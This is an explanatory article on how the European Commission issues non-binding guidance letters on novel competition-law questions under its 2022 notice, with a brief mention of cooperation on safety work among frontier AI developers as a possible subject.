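# European Commission guidance letters on novel competition questions, and whether AI safety cooperation qualifies for one

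## How EU competition law makes companies judge their own agreements

A guidance letter is a published, non-binding statement in which the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), explains how EU competition law applies to a particular agreement or business practice. Companies can ask for one when existing law gives no clear answer. The Commission first provided for such letters in 2004. The current rules, from October 2022, are in its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), or the 2022 notice. The Commission issued its first two guidance letters in 2025, according to its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). One concerned joint purchasing of electric equipment for ports, and the other concerned joint negotiation over patent licences in the car industry.

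Neither letter deals with artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete with one another, but some safety work would require them to cooperate. They might share reports of attacks, or agree to use common tests or slow down development. Competition law applies to all of these arrangements, and there appears to be no guidance letter on any of them, so anyone assessing them has to start from the general rules. Under those rules, the companies themselves must first judge whether their agreements are lawful.

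### What Articles 101 and 102 prohibit

The core of the law is in two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition as their "object or effect" (European Union, 2020, consolidated text). It also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. The article's examples include fixing prices, sharing markets, and limiting or controlling production, technical development or investment.

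Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Being or becoming dominant is lawful. Abuse can include charging unfair prices, or limiting production or technical development at consumers' expense. In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about Google's Android Auto that a dominant company may commit an abuse by refusing to let another company's app work with a platform built for outside apps, even if the app could survive without the platform. Article 102 matters less for cooperation between competitors, which mostly raises questions under Article 101.

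Older documents refer to the same two provisions as Articles 81 and 82. The numbers changed in December 2009 and the substance did not.

### Restrictions by object and by effect

A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that no one has to prove its actual effects on the market. A restriction by effect is unlawful only if someone shows that it harms competition, or is likely to. The outcome of a case often depends on this classification, because proving effects means working out how the market would have developed without the agreement, so the courts keep the object category narrow. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Antitrust Client Briefing Revised Horizontal Regime What Businesses Need to Know* that the Commission follows recent case law and applies the label only to agreements that "reveal in themselves a sufficient degree of harm".

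Suppose two dairies near a border deliver milk to shops in both countries. If they agree on the price of a litre, that is a restriction by object, whether or not the shops ended up paying more. If they agree to share one refrigerated lorry on a remote route, the agreement is not harmful by nature, so an authority would have to assess its effects by checking how many other dairies serve the route and whether shops lose a choice.

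An agreement's form does not determine which category it belongs to. The drug makers Teva and Cephalon signed a settlement in which Teva agreed to delay its generic version of a Cephalon medicine. Teva received most of its reward through a package of lucrative side deals and little as a plain cash payment. The Commission established that the companies would not have made those deals, or not on the same terms, if Teva had not agreed to stay out of the market. In October 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the companies' appeal and confirmed an infringement by both object and effect.

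Exchanging commercially sensitive information can also be a serious matter. Such information, which includes prices and plans, lets competitors predict each other's conduct and so compete less. In March 2025 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld a Commission decision against banks that traded European government bonds. It held that their exchanges of such information, along with price fixing and market sharing, were particularly harmful to competition.

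### The exemption in Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful. Article 101(3) exempts it if it meets all of these conditions:

- It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the companies could do without in reaching that aim.
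- It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Suppose the shared lorry does restrict competition, because neither dairy can now win a shop by offering earlier delivery. One full lorry costs less to run than two half-empty ones, which is an improvement in distribution. Consumers get their share of the saving if the dairies charge the shops less and the shops then charge their customers less. A clause fixing the price of milk would disqualify the arrangement, since the dairies can share a lorry without it. Competition remains as long as the shops can buy elsewhere or get the two dairies to compete on price.

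The treaty text does not exclude restrictions by object from the exemption, though a bare price-fixing agreement is unlikely to meet the conditions. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), the procedural law usually known as Regulation 1/2003, whoever alleges an infringement must prove it, but a company that relies on Article 101(3) must prove that the agreement meets the conditions. A company that expects to need the exemption therefore has reason to collect its evidence before it signs.

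### Who enforces the rules, and what a wrong judgment costs

The Commission shares enforcement with the member states. Each has a competition authority that can order a company to end an infringement, accept binding commitments from it, or fine it. National courts apply the same two articles, typically when one private party sues another. If an agreement may affect trade between member states, national authorities and courts must apply Article 101 to it, and they cannot use national competition law to prohibit an agreement that Article 101 allows. Once the Commission opens proceedings, the national authorities can no longer act on the case. Neither they nor the courts may contradict a formal Commission decision.

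The Commission rarely issues formal decisions. It adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). That is about eleven a year for the whole EU, so the Commission never rules on the great majority of agreements.

Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. Total turnover includes sales unrelated to the agreement, so a company with revenue of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €2 billion. The Commission can fine negligent infringements as well as intentional ones, so a company that carelessly misread the law is also at risk. The amount depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission has five years to act, but for a continuing infringement the period starts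 only when the infringement ends.

Actual fines vary widely. In 2025 the Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their trade association a total of about €458 million for a cartel concerning the recycling of old vehicles. It fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million in its first case punishing a labour market cartel. It fined a maker of a pharmaceutical ingredient and its subsidiary €489,000 for taking part in a cartel for more than 12 years.

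A prohibited agreement is also automatically void, so a company that has invested in reliance on it cannot enforce it against its partner in court. Anyone harmed by the infringement can claim damages in the national courts, and two Court of Justice rulings in 2025 made such claims easier to bring. The January ruling concerned a group of sawmills that had assigned their claims to a single company, which then sued for all of them. The Court held that national law may not block this where claimants have no equivalent way of combining their claims and individual suits would be impossible or excessively difficult. In September it ruled that, after a national authority has found an infringement, the time limit for damages claims cannot start to run until that finding can no longer be appealed, so a company may face claims many years after the conduct.

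A company may also overestimate the risk and give up an agreement that was lawful and useful. Such cases do not appear in the statistics because no authority or court ever hears of them.

### Notification before May 2004

For four decades, companies could ask the Commission whether their agreements complied with competition law. Under Regulation 17, which the Council adopted in February 1962, national courts and authorities could apply the prohibitions, but only the Commission could grant an exemption under what is now Article 101(3). A company whose agreement might restrict competition therefore notified it to the Commission. It could ask for a declaration that the prohibition did not apply, or an individual exemption.

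Formal decisions took a long time, and the Commission adopted few of them. Most notifications ended with a comfort letter, a short administrative letter in which Commission officials wrote that they saw no reason to act and were closing the file. That was often enough for the company to go ahead. But a comfort letter was not a decision, and a national court could still take a different view of the agreement.

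By 2002 the Council had concluded that the system no longer worked. It wrote in the preamble to Regulation 1/2003 that centralisation hampered national courts and authorities in applying the rules, and that notification imposed considerable costs on companies. Handling notifications also kept Commission officials from concentrating on the most serious infringements, such as secret cartels, whose members do not notify their agreements. The workload would have grown when ten countries joined the Union on 1 May 2004, the day the new system began.

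### Self-assessment under Regulation 1/2003

Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification, and applications still pending when it began to apply lapsed. Under Article 1 of the regulation, an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it meets the conditions of Article 101(3) and unlawful if it does not, with "no prior decision to that effect being required" in either case. National authorities and courts gained the power to apply the exemption, and companies could no longer ask for it in advance. Companies now decide for themselves whether an agreement is lawful and bear the risk of error, an arrangement lawyers call self-assessment.

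The Commission defends the arrangement on the ground that companies are close to the facts and have plenty of law to work with. In the 2022 notice the European Commission wrote that they can reliably assess their agreements under Article 101 in the vast majority of cases. It expects them to consult these sources first:

- The case law of the Court of Justice and the General Court, which is the final authority on what the treaty means.
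- Block exemption regulations, in which the Commission exempts whole categories of agreement in advance. The Commission can withdraw the benefit from a particular agreement whose effects turn out to be incompatible with Article 101(3).
- The Commission's guidelines and notices, including general guidelines on Article 101(3) that it issued in 2004.
- The Commission's past decisions, which it has to publish.

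The main text on cooperation between competitors is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), usually called the Horizontal Guidelines. According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations*, they explain how to use two block exemptions, one for certain research and development agreements and one for certain specialisation agreements, and how to assess other common types of cooperation.

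Self-assessment looks likely to stay. The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, and MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026. When the Commission met companies and lawyers in December 2025 to discuss the options, the agenda covered evidence gathering, cooperation between authorities, access to case files and decision-making procedures, but not a return to notification.

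The system is weakest when none of the listed sources covers an agreement. The Council addressed this in recital 38, the last of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that explain the regulation's purpose. It wrote that legal certainty helps to promote innovation and investment, and that companies facing "genuine uncertainty" over novel or unresolved questions may wish to seek informal guidance. The Commission may give such guidance but does not have to. Under Article 10, it can also formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but only on its own initiative and in the public interest, so a company cannot apply for such a decision.

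How much use companies could make of recital 38 depended on the Commission. Its first notice on the subject, in 2004, was deliberately narrow to keep requests for guidance from becoming a new form of notification. By May 2022, the Commission considered self-assessment well enough established to relax that approach, according to its call for evidence, *Anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant market position*.

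## When a question is novel enough for a guidance letter

The Commission published conditions for guidance letters in 2004 and again in 2022. No company received a letter under the 2004 conditions. The 2022 conditions are somewhat less strict. A request must pass two tests, though passing them doesn't entitle a company to a letter. The novelty test requires that existing law and published guidance leave the question without a clear enough answer, and the interest test requires that a public answer add legal certainty.

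### The 2004 notice and its non-use

Under the 2004 notice, a request had to meet three main conditions. The question had to be one that existing law, guidance and precedent did not clarify. An answer had to be useful, given the agreement's economic importance to consumers, how common such agreements were, or the investment at stake. And the Commission had to be able to answer from the information it received, without looking for further facts.

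The Commission wrote that the 2004 tool "was never used" and attributed this to the strict criteria in its announcement of the 2022 revision, which appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts a more flexible antitrust Informal Guidance Notice*. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that few companies approached the Commission, so it had few requests to refuse. *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table* (Ünekbas, 2022) offers a second explanation, which is that companies had to meet several criteria to obtain a letter that was not binding and so was of little use to them. The two explanations may both be right, since a company that expects a refusal and would gain little from a letter has little reason to request one.

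According to Steinvorth's *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance* (2022), the Commission also appears never to have used its power to decide formally that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement.

The Commission did reassure some companies outside the notice during these years. In April 2020 it adopted a temporary framework for companies that wanted to cooperate against shortages during the coronavirus pandemic, and it sent comfort letters that month and in March 2021. Ünekbas also mentions a letter to Gaia-X, a European technology consortium concerned with cybersecurity and with making data usable across systems. Steinvorth thinks the Commission realised from the pandemic letters that companies needed guidance in more situations than it had envisaged. The Commission withdrew the temporary framework on the day it adopted the 2022 notice, and told companies to use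 the notice if supply problems returned.

### What the Commission changed in 2022

The Commission consulted on a draft of its revised informal guidance notice from 24 May to 21 June 2022, as Agence Europe's *Call for feedback on revised antitrust 'informal guidance notice'* (2022) reported. Its call for evidence cited support for individual guidance in cases of genuine uncertainty, which the Commission had found when evaluating the block exemptions for cooperation between competitors and when consulting on sustainability. The Commission adopted the final notice on 3 October.

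| | 2004 notice | 2022 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Novel | Novel or unresolved |
| State of the law | No clarification | No sufficient clarity |
| Published guidance | None, and no precedent | None that is sufficient |
| Reason to answer | An answer would be useful | A public answer would add legal certainty |
| Policy aims of the agreement | Not a listed factor | A listed factor |
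| Investment | Judged against the size of the companies | Judged by its magnitude |
| Further fact-finding | Ruled out a letter | Possible |
| Related cases pending | No letter | Normally no letter |
| Hypothetical questions, abandoned practices, early plans | No letter | No letter |
| Commission's enforcement priorities | A letter must be compatible with them | Unchanged |

Adding "unresolved" brought the notice into line with recital 38 of Regulation 1/2003, which already used both "novel" and "unresolved". A question can be decades old and still unresolved, for instance because the courts have never had to decide it. In practice, the word "sufficient" probably matters more. Competition law consists of broad rules, and a lawyer can find some judgment or guideline that bears on almost any agreement. Under the 2004 wording, the Commission could treat any such text as a clarification. Now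 it has to consider whether the text is clear enough to answer the question.

The end of the fact-finding condition also removed an obstacle to guidance on novel questions. An agreement that raises a new question is often in a market that the European Commission does not know well, so officials are likely to need more facts. The Commission can ask the applicant for them under point 14 of the 2022 notice, use public sources and, in exceptional cases, approach others.

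### The novelty test

Under the novelty test in point 7(a) of the 2022 notice, the agreement must raise "a question of application of the law" that neither the EU legal framework nor published guidance at EU level answers with sufficient clarity. A sufficiently clear answer from any one of four kinds of source is enough to defeat a request.

Case law has the most authority. Since the Android Auto ruling of February 2025, for example, a request about refusing an app access to a platform it could survive without would fail for lack of novelty. A company whose platform was never built for outside apps might still have a novel question, because the ruling concerned platforms that were built for them.

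The Commission's guidelines also count in deciding whether a question is novel. Point 7(a) is clumsily worded and could be read literally to exclude them, because it mentions general guidance "in decision-making practice or previous guidance letters". But under point 4, letters are for uncertainty that remains after a company has consulted all the usual sources for self-assessment, including guidelines.

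The Commission keeps adding to this guidance. On 16 April 2026 it adopted revised guidelines on technology transfer agreements, in which one company licenses rights such as patents to another (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission adopted guidelines on application of Article 101*). Anyone with a question about patent licensing would have to check those guidelines before calling the question novel.

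Still, a request can succeed even when the guidelines have a chapter on the subject, because the Commission may be willing to explain how general principles apply to a first concrete case. The Horizontal Guidelines have had a chapter on sustainability agreements since 2023, but in July 2025 the Commission gave the port operator APM Terminals a letter on a plan to buy electric equipment jointly with other operators. According to A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025), this was the first time the Commission had applied the 2023 guidelines to a sustainability agreement.

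Earlier Commission decisions can also answer a question, to the extent that their reasoning applies to the new agreement. There are few such decisions, and one about a secret cartel may give a company little guidance on an open project with a public benefit.

Guidance letters are the last of the four. Once a published letter answers a question, that question is no longer novel, so a second group of port operators with the same plan would have to read the APM Terminals letter and apply it themselves. The Commission intended this, and in its call for evidence it gave the benefit to other businesses in similar situations as a reason for publishing its guidance. It is less clear how much the pandemic comfort letters count, because the Commission did not send them under the notice.

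A question can still be novel if a national competition authority has given guidance on it, because point 7(a) covers only guidance at EU level. The Dutch authority informally approved agreements on coffee capsule recycling and on banks' sustainability reporting in 2024, according to De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025). The same questions could still pass the novelty test if a company took them to the Commission.

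### New facts and new legal questions

Many agreements are new without raising a new legal question. Suppose the two dairies that share a refrigerated lorry want to replace it with delivery drones. Even if no judgment or guideline has ever mentioned them, the legal question is still whether sharing transport leaves the shops with less choice. The rule is settled, and the dairies have to apply it by counting their competitors on the route.

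A question may be novel if companies that knew every relevant fact about their market would still not know which legal test to apply, or what it requires for an agreement like theirs. If those facts would be enough for them to work out the answer, their problem is a lack of evidence, which a guidance letter is not meant to solve.

The Commission's other letter of July 2025 fits this description. BMW, Mercedes, Volkswagen and thyssenkrupp planned to jointly negotiate licences for patents covering technical standards such as 4G and WiFi. The group resembled a joint purchasing arrangement, for which rules already existed. But as De Brauw explains, the Commission regarded it as a novel form of cooperation because its members were seeking intellectual property licences rather than goods or services. The companies could not have determined whether the purchasing rules applied by gathering more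 facts about the car market.

The APM Terminals plan is less clearly novel. Joint purchasing of equipment was familiar, and mainly the purpose and setting were new. The phrase "question of application" allows for such cases, since a company can know which rule governs its agreement but be unsure how the rule applies to it. It is hard to tell from one letter how far the phrase extends.

### The interest test

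A question can be new and still not deserve a public answer. Point 7(b) therefore contains the interest test, under which a published letter must "provide added value with respect to legal certainty". The Commission judges this, like novelty, on a first look at the agreement, taking into account one or more of these factors:

- The actual or potential economic importance of the goods or services, with particular attention to consumers' interests. Because potential importance counts, a product that hardly anyone buys yet can qualify.
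- The relevance of the agreement's objectives to the Commission's priorities or the interest of the Union. The 2004 notice had no such factor.
- The size of the investments that the companies have made or will make in connection with the agreement. A company may not commit large sums while its agreement could turn out to be void.
- The extent to which similar agreements are common in the EU, or are likely to become so. One letter can then save many companies the same legal work.

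The words "one or more" mean that a request can succeed on a single factor. Two small dairies sharing one lorry would do badly on importance and investment, but the last factor could be enough if rural dairies across Europe were about to adopt the same unusual arrangement. That factor suits a practice that is about to spread better than one that is already common, which has usually attracted some case law or guidance and so is less likely to pass the novelty test.

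If a practice is largely confined to one country, the national authority may be the better place to ask. The European Commission confirmed in a footnote added to the list that national authorities can still give guidance under their own rules.

The factor concerning priorities and the Union's interest is most clearly tied to policy. Both 2025 letters concerned projects whose aims the Commission was promoting at the time, cleaner ports in one case and digital technology for cars in the other. This does not show that a request needs such an aim, because only two letters exist and both plans could also have qualified because of their economic importance.

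### The Commission's discretion

Even if a request passes both tests, the Commission can decide not to write a letter. It wrote in point 4 that applicants have no right to guidance, because such a right would be inconsistent with self-assessment. Under point 6, it may give guidance only where this is compatible with its enforcement priorities.

The notice uses "priorities" in two senses. In the interest test it refers to policy goals, such as cutting emissions, and an agreement that serves one has a better chance of getting a letter. In point 6 it refers to enforcement, the Commission's main task, which guidance must not interfere with. An agreement could therefore serve an important policy goal and still get no letter because the officials who know the sector are busy with a cartel case.

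Ünekbas objects that this discretion makes the outcome hard to predict, although applicants must first give the Commission detailed information about their business. He adds that companies whose plan might be a restriction by object are in an especially weak position. They may need an answer most, but the Commission has little incentive to send them a letter when it can open an investigation instead. The objection is plausible, though neither 2025 letter tests it, because in both cases the Commission saw no serious problem as long as the companies kept to certain limits.

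### Requests the Commission does not consider

Points 8 and 9 of the 2022 notice list several situations in which a request normally fails whatever its merits. Two of them involve pending cases, but they work differently from each other.

The Commission will normally not consider a request if a case before the Court of Justice or the General Court raises an identical or similar question, whoever the parties are. This seems intended to keep the Commission from giving an answer that the courts might contradict within months. The rule would normally have excluded a question like the one in Android Auto while that case was pending, and after the judgment the question would no longer have been novel.

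Proceedings before the Commission, a national authority or a national court are an obstacle to a guidance letter only if they concern the same agreement or practice. A lawsuit in Spain about one company's contract does not prevent another company from asking about its own similar contract. Applicants must declare that, to the best of their knowledge, no national proceedings concern their agreement.

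In both situations, the Commission wrote that it will "normally" not consider the request. The 2004 notice did not include the word "normally", and the Commission has not explained what would justify an exception. It might make one if the agreement is urgent and the court case is likely to last for years.

Point 9 contains no such qualification. The Commission will not answer hypothetical questions, so a trade association cannot ask in the abstract what its members might be allowed to do. It also will not write about a practice that the companies have given up, because a letter is meant to help companies assess what they are doing or about to do.

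Companies can ask about an agreement before they carry it out, provided that planning has "reached a sufficiently advanced stage". The Commission has not defined this stage, but the notice requires applicants to identify all the companies concerned, ask specific questions and supply full information with documents. They can hardly do this until they have settled who will take part and what each will do. They do not need to have signed or started. Both 2025 letters concerned plans, and the carmakers had not yet set up their negotiating group.

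A company that asks for a guidance letter too early is asking a hypothetical question, but if it waits until every detail is fixed, it has already spent money on a project that it may have to change. Point 13 helps a little, since companies can discuss a planned request with officials informally and in confidence before they submit it.

### How a question stops being novel

A question that qualifies for a letter today may not qualify next year, and the clearest recent example concerns Article 102. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which deal with exclusionary abuses, where a dominant company shuts out competitors. The Brussels Times reported in *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026) that the guidelines followed three years of consultation.

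The guidelines run to more than 70 pages. They explain how to establish that a company is dominant, alone or together with others, and when conduct departs from normal competition and is capable of excluding rivals. Separate sections cover particular practices, including these:

- predatory pricing, in which a dominant company sells at a loss to drive others out
- margin squeeze, in which it leaves so little room between its wholesale and retail prices that rivals who depend on its supplies cannot make a profit
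- exclusive dealing, tying and certain rebates
- refusals to supply and restrictions on access
- self-preferencing, in which it treats its own products more favourably than those of competitors.

The last part explains how a dominant company can justify its conduct, for example by showing that the conduct brings efficiencies and that consumers share in them.

Much of this restates case law, which could already defeat a request before September 2026. The larger effect on novelty comes from passages where the Commission explains its position on points that the courts have not dealt with or that are open to interpretation, since those points were the most likely to qualify for a letter. The courts may still disagree with the Commission, but a question stops being novel once there is sufficient general guidance on it, even if no court has settled it.

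The guidelines leave some questions open, and the European Commission wrote that it could not give specific guidance for every possible scenario. They do not deal directly with exploitative abuses, in which a dominant company harms its customers through excessive prices or unfair terms, although the parts on dominance and justification are relevant to them. The guidelines also do not change Article 101, so a question about an agreement between competitors is as novel as it was before September.

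The 2022 notice covers Articles 101 and 102, but no guidance letter on Article 102 appears to exist as of early December 2026. Both 2025 letters concern Article 101, and there is no sign of a third. Dominant companies may have a particular reason not to apply. An applicant must explain how it thinks Article 102 applies to its own conduct, which may mean conceding in writing that it is dominant, and the Commission can later use what it learns from the application in an investigation.

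### Did the revision change much?

Lawyers who compared the two notices in October 2022 mostly considered the changes modest. Steinvorth, of the law firm Noerr, wrote that the Commission had relaxed the criteria "somewhat" and broadened the idea of novelty "a little", and hoped that it would issue guidance letters more often. Bird & Bird's *The Informal Guidance Notice* described the changes as not radical, but as a sign that the Commission was increasingly willing to offer companies legal certainty.

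Ünekbas was much harsher, calling most of the changes cosmetic and accepting only the Union interest factor as truly new. Companies still had to disclose detailed information, the Commission could still keep and use it, and the letter still bound no one. He said this remained an "all-loss, no-gain situation" for companies, and he expected them to keep avoiding guidance letters.

The text supports much of this, since it contains all the burdens he listed and preserves the Commission's discretion. But he gave little weight to the word "sufficient" or to the removal of the fact-finding condition, and the APM Terminals letter suggests that both could matter. The Commission had already published a chapter on sustainability agreements, so under the 2004 wording it could have found that some clarification existed and refused to answer. The carmakers' plan, as a new form of cooperation, would have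 had a better chance under the old novelty condition. It is harder to say whether the plan would have met the old fact-finding condition.

His prediction about use has held up only in part. In July 2025 the Commission formally used its notice on informal guidance for the first time since introducing it in 2004, as Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* pointed out. It issued two letters that month, after 21 years without any. But companies were slow to come forward. De Brauw observes that they seem to have submitted no sustainability plans for almost three years after the revision. The delay may be a little shorter, because A&L Goodbody dates the port operators' proposal to December 2024, more than two years after the revision, and puts the time from request to letter at under seven months.

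Both successful requests were also fairly easy for the Commission to grant. Freshfields notes that the projects were open and voluntary and concerned purchasing and negotiation with suppliers, so neither involved competitors agreeing on what to sell to their own customers. A&L Goodbody expects the quick reply to APM Terminals to encourage requests from other sectors, including defence, critical raw materials and AI. De Brauw was more cautious, writing in December 2025 that it was too early to tell whether guidance letters were becoming a regular practice or were a false start, and a year later the number of successful requests still appears to be two.

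## How a request is handled and what a letter protects against

The 2022 notice contains no application form and no deadline for an answer. The applicant does most of the work, since it has to analyse its own agreement in writing before the Commission will consider it. A letter in principle protects the applicant from Commission fines, but national authorities, courts and anyone claiming damages can still disagree with it.

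### Preparing the request

Under point 10, only a company that has entered into an agreement, or intends to, can ask the Commission for a guidance letter about it. A competitor or customer who thinks the agreement is unlawful can complain to an authority but cannot request a letter. One party may apply without the others but must name them. A trade association can also apply if the question concerns an actual agreement or decision of its own.

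Many applicants will probably begin with the informal talks that point 13 allows with officials of the Directorate-General for Competition, the Commission department that enforces Articles 101 and 102. A company can find out whether officials consider its question novel and which facts they would need, and so avoid the cost of a hopeless application. The talks are confidential, but the Commission has not promised to ignore what it hears. Companies considering whether to confess to a cartel can first consult a designated official on a "no-names" basis, according to the Commission's report on 2025. The 2022 notice does not mention that option for companies seeking guidance.

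The formal request goes to the Commission's Antitrust Registry by post or email. Under point 12, it should include:

- the names of all the companies concerned, and a single contact address
- the specific questions
- full information on every relevant point, with documents
- the applicant's reasons for thinking that the request passes the novelty test and the interest test
- the applicant's own preliminary view of how Article 101 or 102 applies to the question
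- a clear marking of any business secrets.

The applicant's view of how the law applies is likely to be the hardest part to write. The two dairies that want to share a refrigerated lorry would have to explain whether this restricts competition between them and, if so, how the arrangement meets each condition of Article 101(3). They need only explain this to the best of their abilities, so a mistake in their reasoning should not by itself defeat the request. The requirement fits self-assessment because the companies form a view before the Commission comments on it. It also means that they give a careful account of their agreement's weak points to the authority that could fine them.

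### How the Commission examines it

The Commission in principle does not process incomplete applications. If it accepts an application, it works mainly from the information the applicant has supplied. If it also questions other parties, such as customers, it must keep that information confidential, but someone who knows the market might guess from the questions alone that a plan exists.

Under point 15, the Commission may also share the request with the national competition authorities and discuss its substance with them before writing a letter, but it does not have to. It has good reason to consult them because they are not obliged to follow a guidance letter, and this is the best way to find out early whether one of them disagrees.

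Consultation means that more enforcers know about the applicant's agreement. The authorities must observe professional secrecy, but the notice does not address whether one of them could open its own case after reading the request. A company also cannot count on a national authority losing its chance to act after a few months. In January 2025 the Court of Justice held that, in a case like the one before it, EU law did not allow a national rule that gave a competition authority only 90 days to open proceedings once it knew the essential facts.

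The Commission's only commitment on timing, in point 17, is to use its "best efforts" to tell the applicant within a reasonable time whether it plans to write a letter. The letter itself may come much later. Companies with an urgent project therefore have to choose between waiting and going ahead on their own assessment. If they go ahead, they bear the full risk in the meantime because they have no letter to rely on.

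### Refusal, withdrawal and the use of information

If the Commission decides not to issue a letter, it must tell the applicant in writing. The notice does not require it to give reasons and provides no appeal. A refusal does not imply that the agreement is unlawful.

An applicant can withdraw its request at any time, and the Commission will then not issue a letter. A company that expects an unfavourable answer can therefore prevent its publication. Under point 18, however, the Commission keeps the information the applicant supplied and can use it to open a case. Under point 19, it can also open proceedings on the facts in a request even if the request has not been withdrawn.

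No example of the Commission doing this appears to be public, but with so few requests made, that is little reassurance. The information could be enough to start an investigation. In July 2025 the General Court ruled on surprise inspections at tyre manufacturers, which the Commission had ordered after screening public material, including the companies' calls with investors. The court held that public information alone could justify an inspection, although it annulled the part of the order covering an earlier period because the grounds for suspicion were too weak. The Commission would usually learn much more from a guidance request, with its internal documents and legal analysis, than from an investor call.

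The risk of requesting a letter depends on whether the companies have already started carrying out their agreement. If they have only planned it and drop it after an unfavourable reaction, there may be no infringement to pursue. But if they have been carrying it out for, say, two years, they have told the Commission about a possible infringement and when it began.

A company that reports a cartel it belonged to is in some ways better protected than one that asks for guidance. Under the Commission's leniency programme, it can obtain immunity from fines or a reduction. In October 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that people seeking damages may not see its leniency statement, even after the statement has become part of a criminal file. The 2022 notice offers a guidance applicant no immunity in exchange for its information, and no protection against disclosure beyond professional secrecy.

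### Drafting and publication

A guidance letter summarizes the facts and gives the main legal reasoning behind the Commission's view. The Commission may choose to answer only some of the applicant's questions, and it may also comment on matters the applicant did not raise.

The Commission can also limit the letter in advance by setting an expiry date or by making its view depend on certain facts being present or absent. For the dairies, it might write that sharing a lorry raises no concern for five years, provided each continues to set its own prices.

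The Commission publishes every guidance letter on its website, after agreeing with the applicant on a public version without business secrets. The notice does not give the applicant a right to comment on the draft reasoning. If the applicant first sees an unwelcome passage while agreeing on the public version, it is unclear whether it can still withdraw its request, because the Commission may already have issued the letter.

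### The record so far

The port operators and the carmakers both submitted their requests in December 2024, and the Commission issued both letters on 9 July 2025, according to Naydenova's *First informal guidance letters on sustainability related agreements*. These two cases, at about seven months each, are the only guide to how long a request takes. The whole process may take longer, since that figure excludes any informal talks beforehand.

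Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* suggested that the letters might signal more frequent use of a previously neglected tool. Processing time alone does not explain why there was no third letter by early December 2026. A company that applied the day after the first letters came out, and waited as long as the port operators did, would have had its answer in February 2026.

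The number of requests is hard to establish because the notice provides for publishing letters but not refusals or withdrawn requests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies have stopped asking or the Commission has turned them down. For the same reason, the success rate is unknown, even though both known requests led to letters.

### Protection from Commission fines

The main legal benefit of a letter is in point 25, where the European Commission wrote that in principle it will not fine applicants for anything they do "relying in good faith" on the letter. Such fines can be very large, so this protection may be worth more than the letter's legal reasoning.

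The protection depends on the facts. Suppose the Commission tells the dairies that their shared lorry is acceptable because five other dairies serve the same route. They could lose their protection in several ways:

- If only two other dairies served the route when they applied, the letter has no effect. Point 26 makes the guidance conditional on accurate and truthful information, and any material divergence makes the letter "inoperative".
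- If there were five but three have since closed, the facts have materially changed. The dairies can no longer claim to rely on the letter in good faith, even though everything they wrote was true at the time.
- If they use their meetings about the lorry to discuss milk prices, they are doing something that the letter never covered.

A company with a letter therefore has to keep checking that the letter's description is still accurate. The notice does not require the company to report changes to the Commission, and it does not specify how large a change must be to count as material. For example, expanding from one remote route to two might not matter, but expanding to a whole region probably would.

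The commitment covers only the applicants. Another pair of dairies could copy the arrangement from the published letter, but the Commission has not promised to spare them a fine. The position of a company that joins the original project later is less clear. Freshfields describes both 2025 projects as open, so the question could arise. A late entrant could argue that it relied on the same letter for the same conduct, but the wording of point 25 does not support that argument. The safest course is for every company that expects to take part to sign the request.

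Although a letter can protect companies from fines, the Commission can still investigate their agreement and find that it breaks the law. The companies might then have to abandon the agreement and lose what they had invested. The Commission has undertaken to take its earlier letter into account, subject to new facts, new case law, market developments and wider changes in its own policy. A letter can therefore lose much of its value even if the companies change nothing.

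The Commission can also modify or revoke a letter if the public interest requires it. Under a footnote to point 25, it does not have to do so before opening a case and imposing fines on the applicant. This seems to conflict with the promise in the same point, because a company could keep relying on a letter that the Commission no longer agreed with. The footnote may be meant for companies that cannot claim good faith because they supplied false information or ignored a change in the facts, but the text does not limit it to them.

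It is uncertain how far a company could hold the Commission to its published policy on fines. Under point 23, a guidance letter creates no rights. A company fined despite relying honestly on its letter could still argue before the EU courts that the Commission had departed from that policy, and the Commission could reply that the policy applies only "in principle". With only two letters issued, no court appears to have decided the point.

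### Authorities and courts that can disagree

Unlike a formal Commission decision, a guidance letter does not bind national authorities or courts. Under point 27, they may take account of a letter "as they see fit", so a national authority could fine companies for an agreement that the Commission found acceptable. Such a fine seems unlikely where the Commission consulted the authority and the facts have not changed, because the authority would have to explain publicly why it disagreed. A fine is more likely if the agreement has an unusual effect in one country and the letter did not discuss that effect.

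National courts may also reach their own view, and they can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 101. Many of the important judgments of 2025, including Android Auto, began with such a question. Under point 24, a guidance letter cannot prejudge the Court's answer. If the Court interprets the law differently from the Commission, the Court's interpretation prevails, and the companies have to reassess their agreement.

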